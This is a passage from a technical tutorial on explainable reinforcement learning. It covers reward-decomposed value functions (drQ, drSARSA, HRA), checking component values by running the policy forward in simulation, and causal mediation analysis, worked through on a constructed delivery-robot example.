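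drSARSA has a milder form of the same problem. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed that components trained by this rule lead to a globally optimal policy, whereas components that each run Q-learning on their own do not. But engineers usually switch exploration off when they deploy an agent, while the values still include the cost of exploratory mistakes. In the example, the robot's chart would show a collision cost of 0.3 for a lift it never takes. Reducing exploration during training isn't a full remedy. An RDX compares the chosen action with one the agent would normally pass over, and the agent has to try the second action to learn its value.

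For a robot with a separate actor, a′ should be the action the actor would take next, which is the rule MacGlashan and colleagues use. The actor also needs to choose actions the same way in training and evaluation. They sampled its actions at random during training but used its average action in evaluation, so the critic's values were for a slightly noisier policy than the one they evaluated.

### What the drQ theorem promises

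drQ aims at the policy that a value-adding agent follows after training. Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted it from an earlier algorithm for teams of agents and proved that, with a table of values, every component value converges to its correct value under the optimal policy. The theorem has two conditions, both standard for Q-learning. The agent must update every state–action pair infinitely often, and the learning rates must shrink at a suitable pace, so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite.

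Convergence is easier to prove for drQ's total than for its components, because the total follows ordinary Q-learning exactly, while each component estimates the value of a policy that changes whenever the other components change. Standard proofs rely on updates that shrink the error by a fixed factor. drQ's updates don't appear to do this early in training, but the drQ proof shows that they do after a finite number of updates. Intuitively, once the totals are nearly right, the top action in each state stops changing, and each component only has to evaluate a fixed policy. This assumes a single best action in each state. If two actions tie, optimal policies can have equal totals but different components, so the correct split depends on how the agent breaks the tie.

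The theorem describes the limit of infinite training and gives no error bound for an agent trained for a finite time. Such an agent's policy may not be optimal, and even if it is, the component values may still be wrong for that policy.

The theorem no longer applies when a neural network replaces the table. A network shares its weights across states, so an update for one corridor also shifts the estimates for others. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes Q-learning with approximated values as not yet fully understood, and notes that it can be unstable even when the approximation is linear. A modified linear version is provably stable, but its guarantee still allows an error that depends on how well the approximator can fit the true values. Juozapaitis and colleagues do offer a deep-network version of drQ, called drDQN, and support it with experiments.

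Laroche and colleagues studied a rule like drQ's and found another limit. Designers often give each component only the inputs it needs, such as the position of one piece of fruit. Those inputs aren't enough to determine which action has the highest total, so the method is no longer guaranteed to reach the optimal policy. It still converged in all their experiments.

### Cliffworld

Cliffworld is a grid small enough to solve exactly. Juozapaitis and colleagues gave it four reward components: cliffs (−10), a monster (−20), gold (+10) and two treasures (+1 and +15). Reaching a cliff, the monster or a treasure ends the episode. The best policy goes around the cliffs to the larger treasure.

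They trained agents with network versions of all three algorithms. At points during training, they computed the exact component values of the agent's current greedy policy from the known rules of the grid, then measured the average absolute gap between these and the learned values. The gap fell to nearly zero for drQ and drSARSA but stayed large for HRA. Learning curves averaged over five runs, with ten test games at each point, showed that drQ and drSARSA learned the optimal policy and HRA did not.

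The agent that kept walking into a wall below the treasure was the HRA agent, in cell (3,4). It did this because HRA can use a different next action to value each component. Moving up ends the episode, while moving right, into the wall, leaves the agent where it was. HRA then values the treasure as if the agent will go up next, and the gold as if the agent will fetch it. Waiting a step reduces the treasure's value by 1% at the study's discount factor of 0.99, which is at most 0.15 points, while gold even ten steps away appears to add about 9. Moving into the wall therefore has the highest total on every step, and the agent never collects either reward.

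Comparing the component values with the rewards the policy actually collects revealed this error. Checking that the bars add up would not have, because HRA defines its total as the sum of its components, so the bars add up whether or not they are accurate.

The experiment is good evidence about the choice of a′, but it is weak evidence about deep networks because each component had a linear network with one input per grid cell. Each weight held little more than the value of one action in one cell, as in a table. Juozapaitis and colleagues warn that drSARSA's values can produce unintuitive explanations, but in Cliffworld they were qualitatively identical to drQ's. Exploration had fallen to 10% by then, and the harm it does presumably depends on how much reward a random step loses.

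### Errors that show without exact answers

In larger environments, exact values are impractical to compute, but it is still possible to check for values that no policy could produce. For example, a component that only subtracts reward can't have a positive value. In Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues found huge positive HRA values for components that give only penalties, such as the one for high velocity. They traced these to Adam, the optimizer that was adjusting the network's weights. Its adaptive step sizes can push an estimate slightly above zero early in training. The learning rule then uses that estimate as part of its next target, and the error grows.

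Later work makes the diagnosis more plausible but does not confirm it. *Adam on Local Time* (2024) shows that Adam can make unstable updates when the training target changes abruptly, as it does whenever an algorithm refreshes the network that supplies its targets. It proposes resetting Adam's step counter at those moments, but it examines the size of updates, not the sign of component values. The sign errors could also have other causes, since bootstrapping can amplify any early error.

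MacGlashan and colleagues saw a similar problem in an actor–critic agent. After the agent had learned to land, its value for the crash penalty drifted back and forth across zero. The drift was most pronounced when they cut the store of past experience that the agent learns from to 20,000 steps, from its usual million. They fixed it by capping the training target at zero,

$$y_{\text{crash}}=\min\big(0,\;r_{\text{crash}}+\gamma\,Q_{\text{crash}}(s',a')\big)$$

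and by adding a penalty for positive predictions. The crash values then stayed negative, and the policy learned no better or worse than before. This is worth doing, but it guarantees only the sign. A crash value of −1 can still be wrong when the true value is −30.

Another of their cases shows an error that passes every sign check. The agent landed well, and most of its component values matched the rewards it went on to collect, but its value for the landing bonus went flat near the end of each episode. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the bonus. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 100 has a discounted value of about 78 when it is 25 steps away and 100 when it arrives, so the value should rise during the wait. But the agent's inputs stayed constant while the craft sat still, so the network had to output the same value at every step of the wait, and more training could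 not have helped.

The remedy was a new input that counts the steps since the craft stopped moving. To test it, MacGlashan and colleagues recorded 2,000 episodes of a policy trained without the counter, then fitted two new predictors of the landing bonus directly to the discounted rewards in the recordings, one with the counter and one without. On the last 25 steps of 200 further successful landings, the counter reduced the typical error (root mean square) from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised the correlation with the true values from 0.52 to nearly 1.

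Such a flat value may do little harm to an RDX. If the error is the same for both actions, it cancels when one value is subtracted from the other. Conversely, a critic whose values look reasonable can be poor at comparing actions. *VinePPO* (2024) tested this on language models that learn to reason in steps. It estimated the true value of each step from 256 simulated continuations and checked whether the value network could pick the best of five possible next steps. For most of training, the network did little better than chance.

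*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) found that the critic ordered pairs of candidate actions more accurately when the gap between their estimates was larger. Of 195 pairs with different estimates, it ordered 57% correctly, with 53% correct in the smaller half of the gaps and 71% in the largest quarter. Both studies concern total values, and nothing suggests that critics compare components more reliably. Short bars on an RDX chart therefore deserve little trust until someone has checked them. They can also change the MSX, which depends on whether one sum exceeds another.

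### Run the policy forward

The most direct check is to try both actions and count the rewards. Logs of normal operation aren't enough, since they show what followed the chosen action and half of an RDX is about the action the robot didn't take. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) describes a suitable procedure, which it calls "vine" because short simulated runs branch off a main one. It uses the branches for training, but they serve just as well for checking an explanation:

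1. Freeze the policy, with exploration set as it is in deployment.
2. Save the simulator's full state at the decision, including any memory the agent carries.
3. Force the chosen action, let the policy make every later decision, and add up the discounted reward for each component separately.
4. Return to the saved state and do the same with the alternative action, using the same random numbers.
5. Repeat with new random numbers, then average the differences.

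If $G_c^{(i)}(a)$ is the total for component c in run i after action a, the measured difference and its standard error are

$$\hat\Delta_c=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[G_c^{(i)}(a_1)-G_c^{(i)}(a_2)\Big],\qquad \mathrm{SE}_c=\frac{s_c}{\sqrt n}$$

where s_c is the standard deviation of the n differences. A range of about two standard errors either side gives a 95% error bar, to compare with the bar in the RDX. Sharing random numbers means that both routes face the same sensor noise and the same pedestrians where possible, so less of the difference comes from luck.

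Estimating the value of a rare event takes many runs. Suppose, in another constructed case, that the robot has a 4% chance of crashing in the corridor and a crash costs 100. The true collision value is −4. After 100 runs, the error bar stretches from roughly −8 to 0, and after 1,000 from about −5.2 to −2.8. With the other values in the robot's original table, the detour is the better route only if the corridor's collision value is below −7. A hundred runs would therefore be too few to tell which route is better, but a thousand would be enough. If none of the first hundred runs contains a crash, the formula gives an error of zero, although the true crash rate could still be about 3%.

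Averages also matter more than typical runs. Kim and colleagues define their component values as averages, but the simulation strategy they borrow generates only the most probable future. The average and the most probable future hardly differ in a system with little randomness. In the corridor, however, the most probable future contains no crash, so the simulated collision cost would be zero.

Simulations from a saved state can be a misleading check if the agent can't see that state exactly. Yau and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart using only coarse categories of position, speed and angle. Every simulation from one exact state gave the same future, but the agent's learned expectations were spread over many futures because many exact states looked the same to it. This kind of mismatch doesn't mean that the agent learned badly. When inputs are coarse, it is fairer to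 start the simulations from a range of states that look the same to the agent.

All of this requires a simulator that you can reset to any state, which isn't possible in a physical building. It also measures values in the simulator rather than in the real building. If simulated pedestrians step aside more readily than real ones, the corridor will seem safer than it is, even though the error bars will be very small.

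### Fit the values afterwards or train with them

An engineer who has a finished robot but no component values can estimate them by simulation, as Kim and colleagues do, or by fitting a predictor to recorded runs, as MacGlashan and colleagues did for the landing bonus. Neither method alters the robot, and both can estimate values for the exact policy it uses. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri and Russo, 2025) describes a learned alternative that predicts the expected outcome at each future step, for the best action and for others.

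Nobody can split the agent's existing total into its components, because a total of −12 could come from endless combinations of time, collision and battery penalties. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) make the same point about splitting a value by time in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*. They also found that training only the sum of the parts did not produce the right parts, and that each part needed its own target. They therefore retrained existing Atari agents to predict each of the next several rewards, and the retrained agents scored close to the originals. But a retrained agent is a new agent, and a similar score doesn't show that it would make the same choice as the original at a particular junction, or make it for the same reason.

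Component values fitted afterwards are an outside observer's predictions. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) distinguishes an agent's behaviour from predictions about it, and notes that whoever makes the predictions may use different information from the agent. For example, including the landing counter made the predictions far more accurate, but the policy in those recordings had never received the counter and could not have acted on it.

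Training with components from the start preserves the estimates that shaped the policy, including the wrong ones. An agent that adds component values also uses these estimates to choose each action. But training this way makes learning harder. MacGlashan and colleagues' first version often performed worse than the ordinary algorithm. A later version matched the ordinary algorithm's performance, but on one walking task it ran at 26 training steps per second, compared with 174 without components.

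For a new robot, it's best to train with reward components and then check their values by simulation. The simulated values show what would have happened, while the trained values may show why the robot chose as it did. Replacing the trained values with more accurate ones would remove any evidence of a mistake in them.

### An inaccurate value can be the real cause

Suppose the simulation shows that the corridor's true collision value is −4, as in the crash example, and that the rest of the robot's table is correct.

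| Reward component | Detour | Straight on, estimated | Straight on, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −6 | −2 | −2 |
| Collision | −1 | −9 | −4 |
| Battery | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | −10 | −12 | −7 |

The detour was a mistake that lost the robot 3 points overall. It gained 3 points on collisions but lost 6 on time and battery. With the true values, the detour has no MSX, because its one advantage doesn't outweigh its drawbacks.

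But if the robot chooses by adding its estimates, it turned because of the false −9, and would have gone straight on if the value had been −4. "It took the detour because it overestimated the collision penalty" is therefore a faithful explanation. It is also more useful to an engineer than the corrected table, which shows only that the robot should have done something else. HRA's imagined gold is a similar published case, since the exact values give no reason to walk into a wall.

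An explanation can also be accurate without being faithful to why the agent acted. In the world-models study, the agent succeeded 54% of the time when it acted on one candidate action, and 70% of the time when it chose among four candidates using the critic's values for the states they led to. The critic's values therefore contained useful information that the agent didn't use when it acted on one candidate. A chart of those values could be fairly accurate and still give the wrong reason for what the agent did.

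The delivery robot can illustrate all four combinations:

| | Faithful: the collision estimate caused the turn | Unfaithful: something else caused the turn |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate:** the true value is −9 | The robot adds its estimates and rightly avoids a crowded corridor | The corridor is crowded, but the actor turned because of a yellow stripe |
| **Inaccurate:** the true value is −4 | The robot adds its estimates, and the false −9 sends it the long way round | The critic's −9 is false, and the actor turned because of the stripe |

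Simulation can show an engineer whether the robot's estimates are accurate (the row), but not whether the robot uses them to choose its actions (the column). That second fact determines whether a repair will work. If the robot chooses by adding its estimates, correcting the −9 changes its route. If its actor is following stripes, correcting the critic after training makes the chart more accurate but doesn't stop the robot from turning.

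## Define the total, direct and indirect effects

A collision estimate and a learned habit can also push the robot towards the same turn, in which case the estimate is only part of the cause. An engineer deciding which of the two to repair will want to know how much of the robot's response goes through the estimate. *Mediation analysis* is the part of statistics that defines and measures such shares. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, traces it to the path analysis of the 1920s. Until the 1980s, most of this work assumed linear effects, an assumption that rarely fits an agent choosing between two routes.

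### Causal graphs and interventions

A *causal graph* has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to every other variable that it directly affects. A missing arrow is also a claim, because it rules out a direct influence. Each node has an equation that computes its value from the nodes pointing to it and from a noise term U, which covers everything the graph leaves out. The graph and its equations together form a *structural causal model*. For a cause X, a mediator M and an outcome Y, the equations are

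$$X=U_X,\qquad M=f_M(X,U_M),\qquad Y=f_Y(X,M,U_Y)$$

A *mediator* is a variable through which the cause acts on the outcome. Here X affects Y along two paths, a direct one and an indirect one through the mediator M.

An *intervention* replaces one equation and leaves the rest alone. The intervention do(X = 1) sets X to 1, whatever value it would otherwise have had. This can have different results from observing cases where X is already 1. In Pearl's example of an optional educational programme, highly motivated students may be more likely both to join and to do their homework, so comparing students who joined with students who didn't would not isolate the programme's effect. Assigning students at random solves this problem.

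The robot's logs could mislead in the same way if pedestrians and delivery trolleys both fill the corridor at lunchtime. An engineer with a simulator can instead add a pedestrian to a saved scene and change nothing else.

### Choose a cause, a mediator and an outcome

The following example is constructed. The delivery robot is at its junction, and the engineer picks three yes-or-no variables:

- X is 1 if a pedestrian is in view in the corridor.
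- M is 1 if the robot's estimate of the corridor's collision cost is above a threshold that the engineer set beforehand.
- Y is 1 if the robot takes the detour.

The indirect path runs from the pedestrian to the estimate to the detour. The direct path covers every other route by which a pedestrian could make the robot turn. Suppose the corridor has a crossing with yellow stripes that light up when someone approaches, and the robot has learned to turn at lit stripes. That reaction belongs to the direct path, even though it has several steps, because "direct" only means "not through this mediator". Permanently painted stripes would belong to neither path. The robot would turn at them with or without a pedestrian, so they would only raise the rate at which it turns when the corridor is empty.

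Choosing X means choosing two situations to compare, here a corridor with a pedestrian and one without. Mediation analysis measures how the action changes between them, whereas a reward difference explanation (RDX) compares two actions in the same situation. The engineer has to decide what the alternative situation is, because an empty corridor and a corridor with a pedestrian farther away could give different answers.

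The choice of M needs just as much care. If the robot chooses a route by adding up component values, its collision estimate is an obvious mediator. If a separate actor chooses the route, the mediator has to be something inside that actor, such as a prediction of a collision.

Splitting the estimate into high and low also loses detail. If a pedestrian raises the estimated cost from 9 to 14 and both values count as high, any influence of that rise on the robot's choice is included in the direct effect.

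### Four effects

The definitions use *potential outcomes*. $Y_x$ and $M_x$ are the values that Y and M would take if someone set X to x, and $Y_{x,m}$ is the value that Y would take if someone set X to x and M to m. Setting x to 1 and m to $M_0$ gives $Y_{1,M_0}$, which is what the robot would do with a pedestrian in view if its collision estimate were what it would have been in the empty corridor. This combination might never occur in normal operation, but the equations still define $Y_{1,M_0}$.

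| Effect | Definition | Comparison for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | $\mathbb{E}[Y_1]-\mathbb{E}[Y_0]$ | Pedestrian or no pedestrian, with the estimate free to respond |
| Controlled direct effect at m | $\mathbb{E}[Y_{1,m}]-\mathbb{E}[Y_{0,m}]$ | Pedestrian or no pedestrian, with the estimate fixed at m both times |
| Natural direct effect | $\mathbb{E}[Y_{1,M_0}]-\mathbb{E}[Y_0]$ | A pedestrian appears, but the estimate stays as it would have been without one |
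| Natural indirect effect | $\mathbb{E}[Y_{0,M_1}]-\mathbb{E}[Y_0]$ | No pedestrian appears, but the estimate changes as if one had |

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that an experiment that randomises only the cause cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. According to Pearl, researchers then neglected natural effects for nine years because they seemed to have no empirical content. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, revived interest in natural effects by giving the definitions above and the conditions under which researchers can estimate these effects from data.

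The controlled and natural direct effects can differ sharply. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when taking a drug that, for this patient, works only with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because without the drug the patient takes no aspirin, and without aspirin the drug does nothing. The controlled direct effect is not zero if aspirin is fixed at a full dose. If aspirin alone doesn't help the illness, the natural indirect effect is also zero, even though the drug cures the patient.

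Which direct effect to use depends on the question. An engineer who plans to cap the robot's collision estimate at some level needs the controlled effect at that level. Someone who wants to know how the robot's response normally arises needs the natural effects. Fixing the mediator blocks the indirect path and leaves the direct effect. There is no controlled indirect effect, because no variable in the graph can be fixed to block the direct arrow.

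Pearl's other main example is sex discrimination in hiring, with qualifications as the mediator. The natural direct effect is the change in men's hiring if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women. The natural indirect effect is the change if men instead had women's qualifications. The direct effect matters to someone considering blind applications, and the indirect effect to someone considering education reform. An engineer faces a similar choice between retraining the robot's reaction to stripes and correcting its collision estimate.

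### The pedestrian calculation

Suppose the engineer has measured these probabilities for the constructed robot:

| | Chance of a high estimate | Chance of a detour if the estimate is low | Chance of a detour if the estimate is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pedestrian | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Pedestrian | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Without a pedestrian, the robot takes the detour with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14. With a pedestrian, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.87. The total effect is the difference, 0.73.

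The controlled direct effect is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 with a low estimate and 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 with a high one. The natural effects come from the *mediation formula*, which Pearl derived for graphs like this one and which holds only under assumptions about causes that the variables share:

$$\mathrm{NDE}=\sum_m\big[\mathbb{E}(Y\mid X{=}1,m)-\mathbb{E}(Y\mid X{=}0,m)\big]\,P(m\mid X{=}0)$$

$$\mathrm{NIE}=\sum_m\mathbb{E}(Y\mid X{=}0,m)\,\big[P(m\mid X{=}1)-P(m\mid X{=}0)\big]$$

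The natural direct effect is the average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how often each level of the estimate occurs without a pedestrian. For the robot, that is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52. For the natural indirect effect, only the probability of a high estimate changes, rising by 0.7. Without a pedestrian, a high estimate raises the probability of a detour by 0.2, so the effect is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

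The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.66, which is 0.07 short of the total. The chance of a detour in each of the four possible combinations shows where the rest comes from:

| | Estimate behaves as if the corridor were empty | Estimate behaves as if a pedestrian were there |
|---|---|---|
| No pedestrian | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Pedestrian | 0.66 | 0.87 |

Moving from left to right adds 0.14 in the top row and 0.21 in the bottom row. The increases differ because a high estimate raises the chance of a detour by 0.3 when a pedestrian is in view and by 0.2 otherwise. Multiplying that difference of 0.1 by the 0.7 rise in the chance of a high estimate gives the missing 0.07. This amount depends on both the pedestrian's influence on the estimate and the direct path, so it can't be attributed to either alone.

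Pearl proves that the total effect always equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change starts with the pedestrian in view and returns only the estimate to its empty-corridor behaviour. This lowers the chance of a detour from 0.87 to 0.66, an indirect effect of −0.21. The natural direct effect is 0.52, so the total effect is 0.52 − (−0.21) = 0.73. In a linear model, reversing the change flips the sign of the indirect effect but not its size, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

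### What share goes through the estimate

The share of the total effect that goes through the estimate therefore depends on the definition. The estimate could produce 19% of the total effect (0.14/0.73) by itself, with the direct path switched off, while 29% (0.21/0.73) would disappear if the estimate stopped responding to pedestrians. Both figures are correct, so a report that gives a "mediated share" has to define it.

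A third figure, the percentage by which the effect would shrink, is useful to an engineer who can force the estimate to stay low on every trip. The pedestrian's effect would then fall from 0.73 to 0.50, a reduction of 32%. Robins and Greenland proposed a similar measure for medicine, the fraction of exposure-caused disease that doctors could prevent by controlling the mediator. They showed that a suitable trial can estimate this fraction even when the exposure and the mediator interact.

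The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele reconciled these figures by dividing the total effect into four parts. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the formulas, and for the robot they produce these values:

| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect with a low estimate | 0.6 − 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Interaction without mediation | 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Interaction with mediation | 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.07 |
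| Mediation without interaction | 0.2 × 0.7 | 0.14 |

The four values add up to 0.73. The 19% includes only the last row, the 29% the last two, and the 32% the last three. The second row exists because the estimate is sometimes high even in an empty corridor. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) point out in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that statisticians often treat the part in the third row as a nuisance, but argue that it can carry important clinical information. In the robot's case, it would show an engineer that the two paths reinforce each other and that repairing one will weaken the other's effect.

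Percentages of the total effect are a poor summary when the direct and indirect effects work in opposite directions. Pearl's example is a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also encourages clots, so the pill lowers the risk indirectly by preventing pregnancies, even if it raises the risk directly. If the two effects cancelled, the total effect would be zero and a percentage of it would be meaningless. It's best to report the effects themselves alongside any percentage.

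These effects are also averages over many visits to the junction, so they don't show why the robot turned on one occasion. In 100 visits with a pedestrian, the robot turns about 87 times, and up to 14 of those turns might have happened without the pedestrian. The other 73 or more, at least 84% of the turns, would not have. To find out whether the pedestrian caused a particular turn, an engineer would have to replay that visit without the pedestrian, using the same random numbers.

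Under all three definitions, less than a third of the pedestrian's effect depends on the collision estimate. The explanation "It turned because of its collision estimate" would therefore leave out most of what makes this robot respond to pedestrians.

### The answer depends on the graph

The calculation assumed that the estimate affects the robot's choice, but the probabilities alone cannot establish this. If the estimate comes from a critic that the robot doesn't consult when it acts, there is no arrow from the estimate to the detour, and the indirect effect is zero.

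The robot's logs could still contain the same probabilities. The actor and the critic both receive the camera image, and a fast-walking pedestrian might both raise the critic's estimate and make the actor more likely to turn. High estimates would then accompany detours without causing them, and the mediation formula would give 0.14 for an effect that doesn't exist.

At the other extreme is an agent that chooses by computing the value of each action. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, build causal graphs for agents that plan with a Markov decision process. One graph runs from features of the situation, such as the agent's position, to the state and then to the action. It describes a fixed policy, which need not be optimal. A second graph describes the computation that finds an optimal policy. Its nodes are the rewards R, the transition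 probabilities T, the state values V and the resulting actions, and its central equation is

$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

An intervention on this second graph changes a reward or a transition probability, and a program then recomputes the optimal policy. Roughly, Nashed and colleagues count a variable as a cause if changing it would change the action, even if other variables must change first. They also score each cause's *responsibility*. The score starts from 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other variables that must change, and their algorithm, Mean RESP, averages over many such cases.

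They tested it on a simulated robot that can repair itself and head for any of four goals. When each repair subtracted 1 point, the rewards at two of the goals were causes of a move to the left, with scores of 0.30 and 0.55. When each repair instead added 2 points, only the second of those rewards was a cause. This result revealed a badly designed reward, because the robot now did best by stopping at a service point and repairing itself over and over, so it would never reach the first goal.

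This second graph suits an agent that plans this way, but a trained network may be running a different computation. Raising the collision penalty after training may change the optimal policy, but it won't change the network's choices. Nashed and colleagues write that questions about different rewards or transitions are "not possible" for a neural-network policy, because its model of the world isn't available in an interpretable form. They doubt that the results would mean much to a human user even if someone ran the calculations anyway. Questions about a different state are still possible, since anyone can give the network a different input.

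They also list Juozapaitis and colleagues' reward decomposition among methods that lack a formal causal analysis. This is fair, even though some agents choose actions by adding component values.

Three robots could respond to pedestrians equally often and still have very different mediated shares:

| Graph | Robot it describes | Share of the effect that is mediated |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian → values of both routes → detour | Always takes the route with the higher value | 100%, with all the values as the mediator |
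| Pedestrian → collision estimate → detour, plus a direct arrow | Uses the estimate and other cues | 19% or 29% in the example |
| Collision estimate ← pedestrian → detour | Has an actor that ignores the critic's estimate | 0% |

Anyone who draws the first graph for a trained network assumes that its choices depend entirely on values, which is what a test of the explanation should establish.

### Other causes and other outcomes

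Causal methods for reinforcement learning can also differ in the cause and outcome they study. Kekić and colleagues disturb a policy's actions at random and study the effect on the total reward in an episode. They call each disturbance a *shift intervention* because it shifts the policy's output without changing the policy's equation.

An episode contains too many variables for a readable graph, so the method learns a smaller one. One function condenses all the states and actions into a single high-level cause, Z, and another condenses all the shifts into a single intervention on Z. The functions should have *interventional consistency*, which means that shifting the actions and then condensing the results gives about the same distribution as condensing first and then intervening on Z. Kekić and colleagues prove that, for a class of models with additive noise, a perfectly consistent Z is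 unique apart from its scale and starting point, if one exists. Without uniqueness, two analysts could find different explanations that fit equally well.

In a pendulum swing-up task, the method showed that one policy did better clockwise than counterclockwise, although the task is symmetric. Another policy kept letting the pendulum tip over at the top, and the learned functions correctly indicated which way it should have pushed. A simulated table-tennis robot lost reward when it swung its arm forward too early. It also had trouble with balls towards the outer edge of the table, which a separate check of 400 missed balls confirmed.

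The method would identify which changes to the delivery robot's steering reduce its reward, but it would not divide the pedestrian's effect on the robot's choice into direct and indirect parts. The method also routes every effect of the shifts through Z, so there is no direct effect on total reward to measure.

Herlau and Larsen (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning of Causal Variables Using Mediation Analysis*, do use the natural indirect effect, again with total reward as the outcome. Their cause is a choice between two policies, and their mediator is an event during the episode. In one of their environments, an agent has to pick up a key and open a door to reach its goal, and the event might be opening the door. The method doesn't start with a known mediator. It trains a network to find an event with as large an indirect effect as possible, along with a policy that brings the event about.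 For yes-or-no variables, the formula becomes a product:

$$\mathrm{NIE}=\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z{=}1,\pi_a]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z{=}0,\pi_a]\big)\times\big(P(Z{=}1\mid\pi_b)-P(Z{=}1\mid\pi_a)\big)$$

Z is the event, π_a is the ordinary policy and π_b is the policy that tries to cause the event. The first factor is how much more reward π_a collects when the event happens, and the second is how much more often π_b makes it happen. The delivery robot's 0.2 × 0.7 has the same form. But a large indirect effect here means opening the door is a useful step towards the goal. It doesn't explain why the agent chose any single action.

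### Several reward components

A pedestrian can change more than one component value. In another constructed case, the robot always takes the route with the higher total, and it expects a pedestrian to slow it down as well as to raise the risk of a collision:

| Reward component | Detour | Straight on, empty corridor | Straight on, pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −6 | −2 | −4 |
| Collision | −1 | −3 | −6 |
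| Battery | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | −10 | −6 | −11 |

The robot goes straight on if the corridor is empty and takes the detour if there's a pedestrian, so the total effect is 1. With the collision estimate as the only mediator, the natural indirect effect is zero, because changing that estimate to −6 while everything else stays as in the empty corridor makes going straight on worth −9, which is still better than the detour. The natural indirect effect through time is also zero, because changing only the time estimate makes going straight on worth −8. The robot takes the detour only when both estimates change.

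Starting from the corridor with a pedestrian gives the opposite result. Returning either estimate to its empty-corridor value makes the robot go straight on, which removes the whole effect. The mediated shares for time and collision are therefore 0% each by the first definition and 100% each by the second. Neither pair adds up to 100%, so a pie chart of "how much each component contributed" would misrepresent them.

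With the pedestrian there, the detour is better by 5 on collision and worse by 2 each on time and battery, so the minimal sufficient explanation for the turn, MSX⁺, is {collision}. This compares the two routes correctly, but it doesn't follow that the pedestrian made the robot turn by changing the collision estimate alone, because without the expected delay the robot would have gone straight on.

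One solution is to treat all the component values as a single *joint mediator*. For this robot, the natural indirect effect through all three is 1 and the natural direct effect is zero, as they must be for any agent that always chooses the highest total. A direct effect well above zero would show that something besides the component values influences the choice. The joint effect doesn't show which component matters. An engineer who needs to know that should also report the effect of changing each component alone and the effect of changing all the others while holding it fixed. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* extends the four-part division above to cases like this one, where two mediators can interact.

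The effects through separate mediators are harder to define when one mediator affects another. Suppose an actor's internal prediction of collisions affects its prediction of delay, because the robot will have to brake for people. The collision prediction can then affect the turn both directly and through the predicted delay.

Pearl defines *path-specific effects* for such cases by controlling what passes along each arrow. To isolate the path from pedestrian to collision to delay to detour, we let the collision prediction respond to the pedestrian. The delay prediction uses this new collision prediction, but its other inputs keep their empty-corridor values. The final choice then uses the new delay prediction and the collision prediction from the empty corridor. The resulting change in the chance of a detour is the effect along that path.

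Although this effect is clearly defined, Pearl notes that it cannot be worked out from ordinary data and experiments on the variables, even if the graph has no hidden shared causes. The joint effect doesn't depend on how the mediators affect one another, so it is safer to report when an engineer doesn't know which predictions feed into which others.

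## Check the assumptions that identify the effects

In the pedestrian example, the mediation formula gave an indirect effect of 0.14. That figure is correct only if certain assumptions hold, but the formula gives the same answer even if they don't. Data *identify* a causal effect if we could compute the effect from enough data of that kind, and the assumptions that make this possible are called identification assumptions.

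Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues (2020) set out these assumptions in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis*, after a more basic requirement that the cause come before the mediator and the mediator before the outcome. Many analyses still break this rule, according to reviews. The delivery robot would break it if its critic ran after its actor in each control cycle, because an estimate that arrives after the turn can't have caused it.

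### The assumptions behind natural effects

In the table, C stands for background variables that the engineer has recorded and that a pedestrian doesn't change, such as the time of day. The symbol ⫫ means "is independent of", and whatever follows the vertical bar is held fixed. The violations are invented examples.

| Assumption | In symbols | How the robot could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | $Y=Y_{x,m}$ if $X=x$ and $M=m$; $M=M_x$ if $X=x$ | "High" covers estimated costs of 9 and 14, which affect the actor differently |
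| Positivity | $0<P(X{=}1\mid C)<1$; $P(M{=}m\mid X{=}0,C)>0$ for every m that occurs when X = 1 | The estimate is never high in an empty corridor |
| No unmeasured cause–outcome confounding | $X ⫫ Y_{x,m}\mid C$ | Lunchtime brings both pedestrians and trolleys, and the robot also turns for trolleys |
| No unmeasured cause–mediator confounding | $X ⫫ M_x\mid C$ | Fewer people walk past in the evening, when poor light raises the estimate |
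| No unmeasured mediator–outcome confounding | $M ⫫ Y_{x,m}\mid X{=}x,\,C$ | A wet floor raises the estimate and separately makes the actor turn |
| No mediator–outcome confounder that the cause changes | Implied by $M_1 ⫫ Y_{0,m}\mid C$ | A pedestrian switches on an internal "danger" feature that feeds both the estimate and the actor |

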